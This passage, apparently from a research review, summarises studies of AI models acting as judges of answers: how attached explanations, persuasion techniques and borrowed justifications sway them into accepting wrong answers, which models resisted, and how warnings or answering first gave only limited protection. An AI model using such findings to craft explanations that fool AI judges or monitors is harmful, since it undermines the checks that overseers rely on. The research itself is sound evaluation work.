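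Cai and colleagues included controls that most of the experiments on people lack. Generic text that resembled an explanation but had no relevant content made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much less willing. This suggests that extra text alone did not persuade the judges, and that an explanation had to support the particular answer. Such support is one aspect of coherence, but the researchers did not vary how well the parts of an explanation fitted together. They also tested 41 persuasion techniques, and those with stronger rhetoric did not mislead the judges more.

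Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not have this weakness. Both rejected more wrong answers when a plain justification was included, with Gemini's rate rising from 61.5% without an explanation to 67.7%. The type of evidence may matter too. Chen and colleagues' AI judges were rarely misled, but they had a written review that refuted each wrong recommendation, whereas a model judging a picture has to find the contradiction itself.

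Cai and colleagues also tried warning the AI judges to be cautious and having them answer the question themselves before judging the given answer. Both gave only limited or inconsistent protection.
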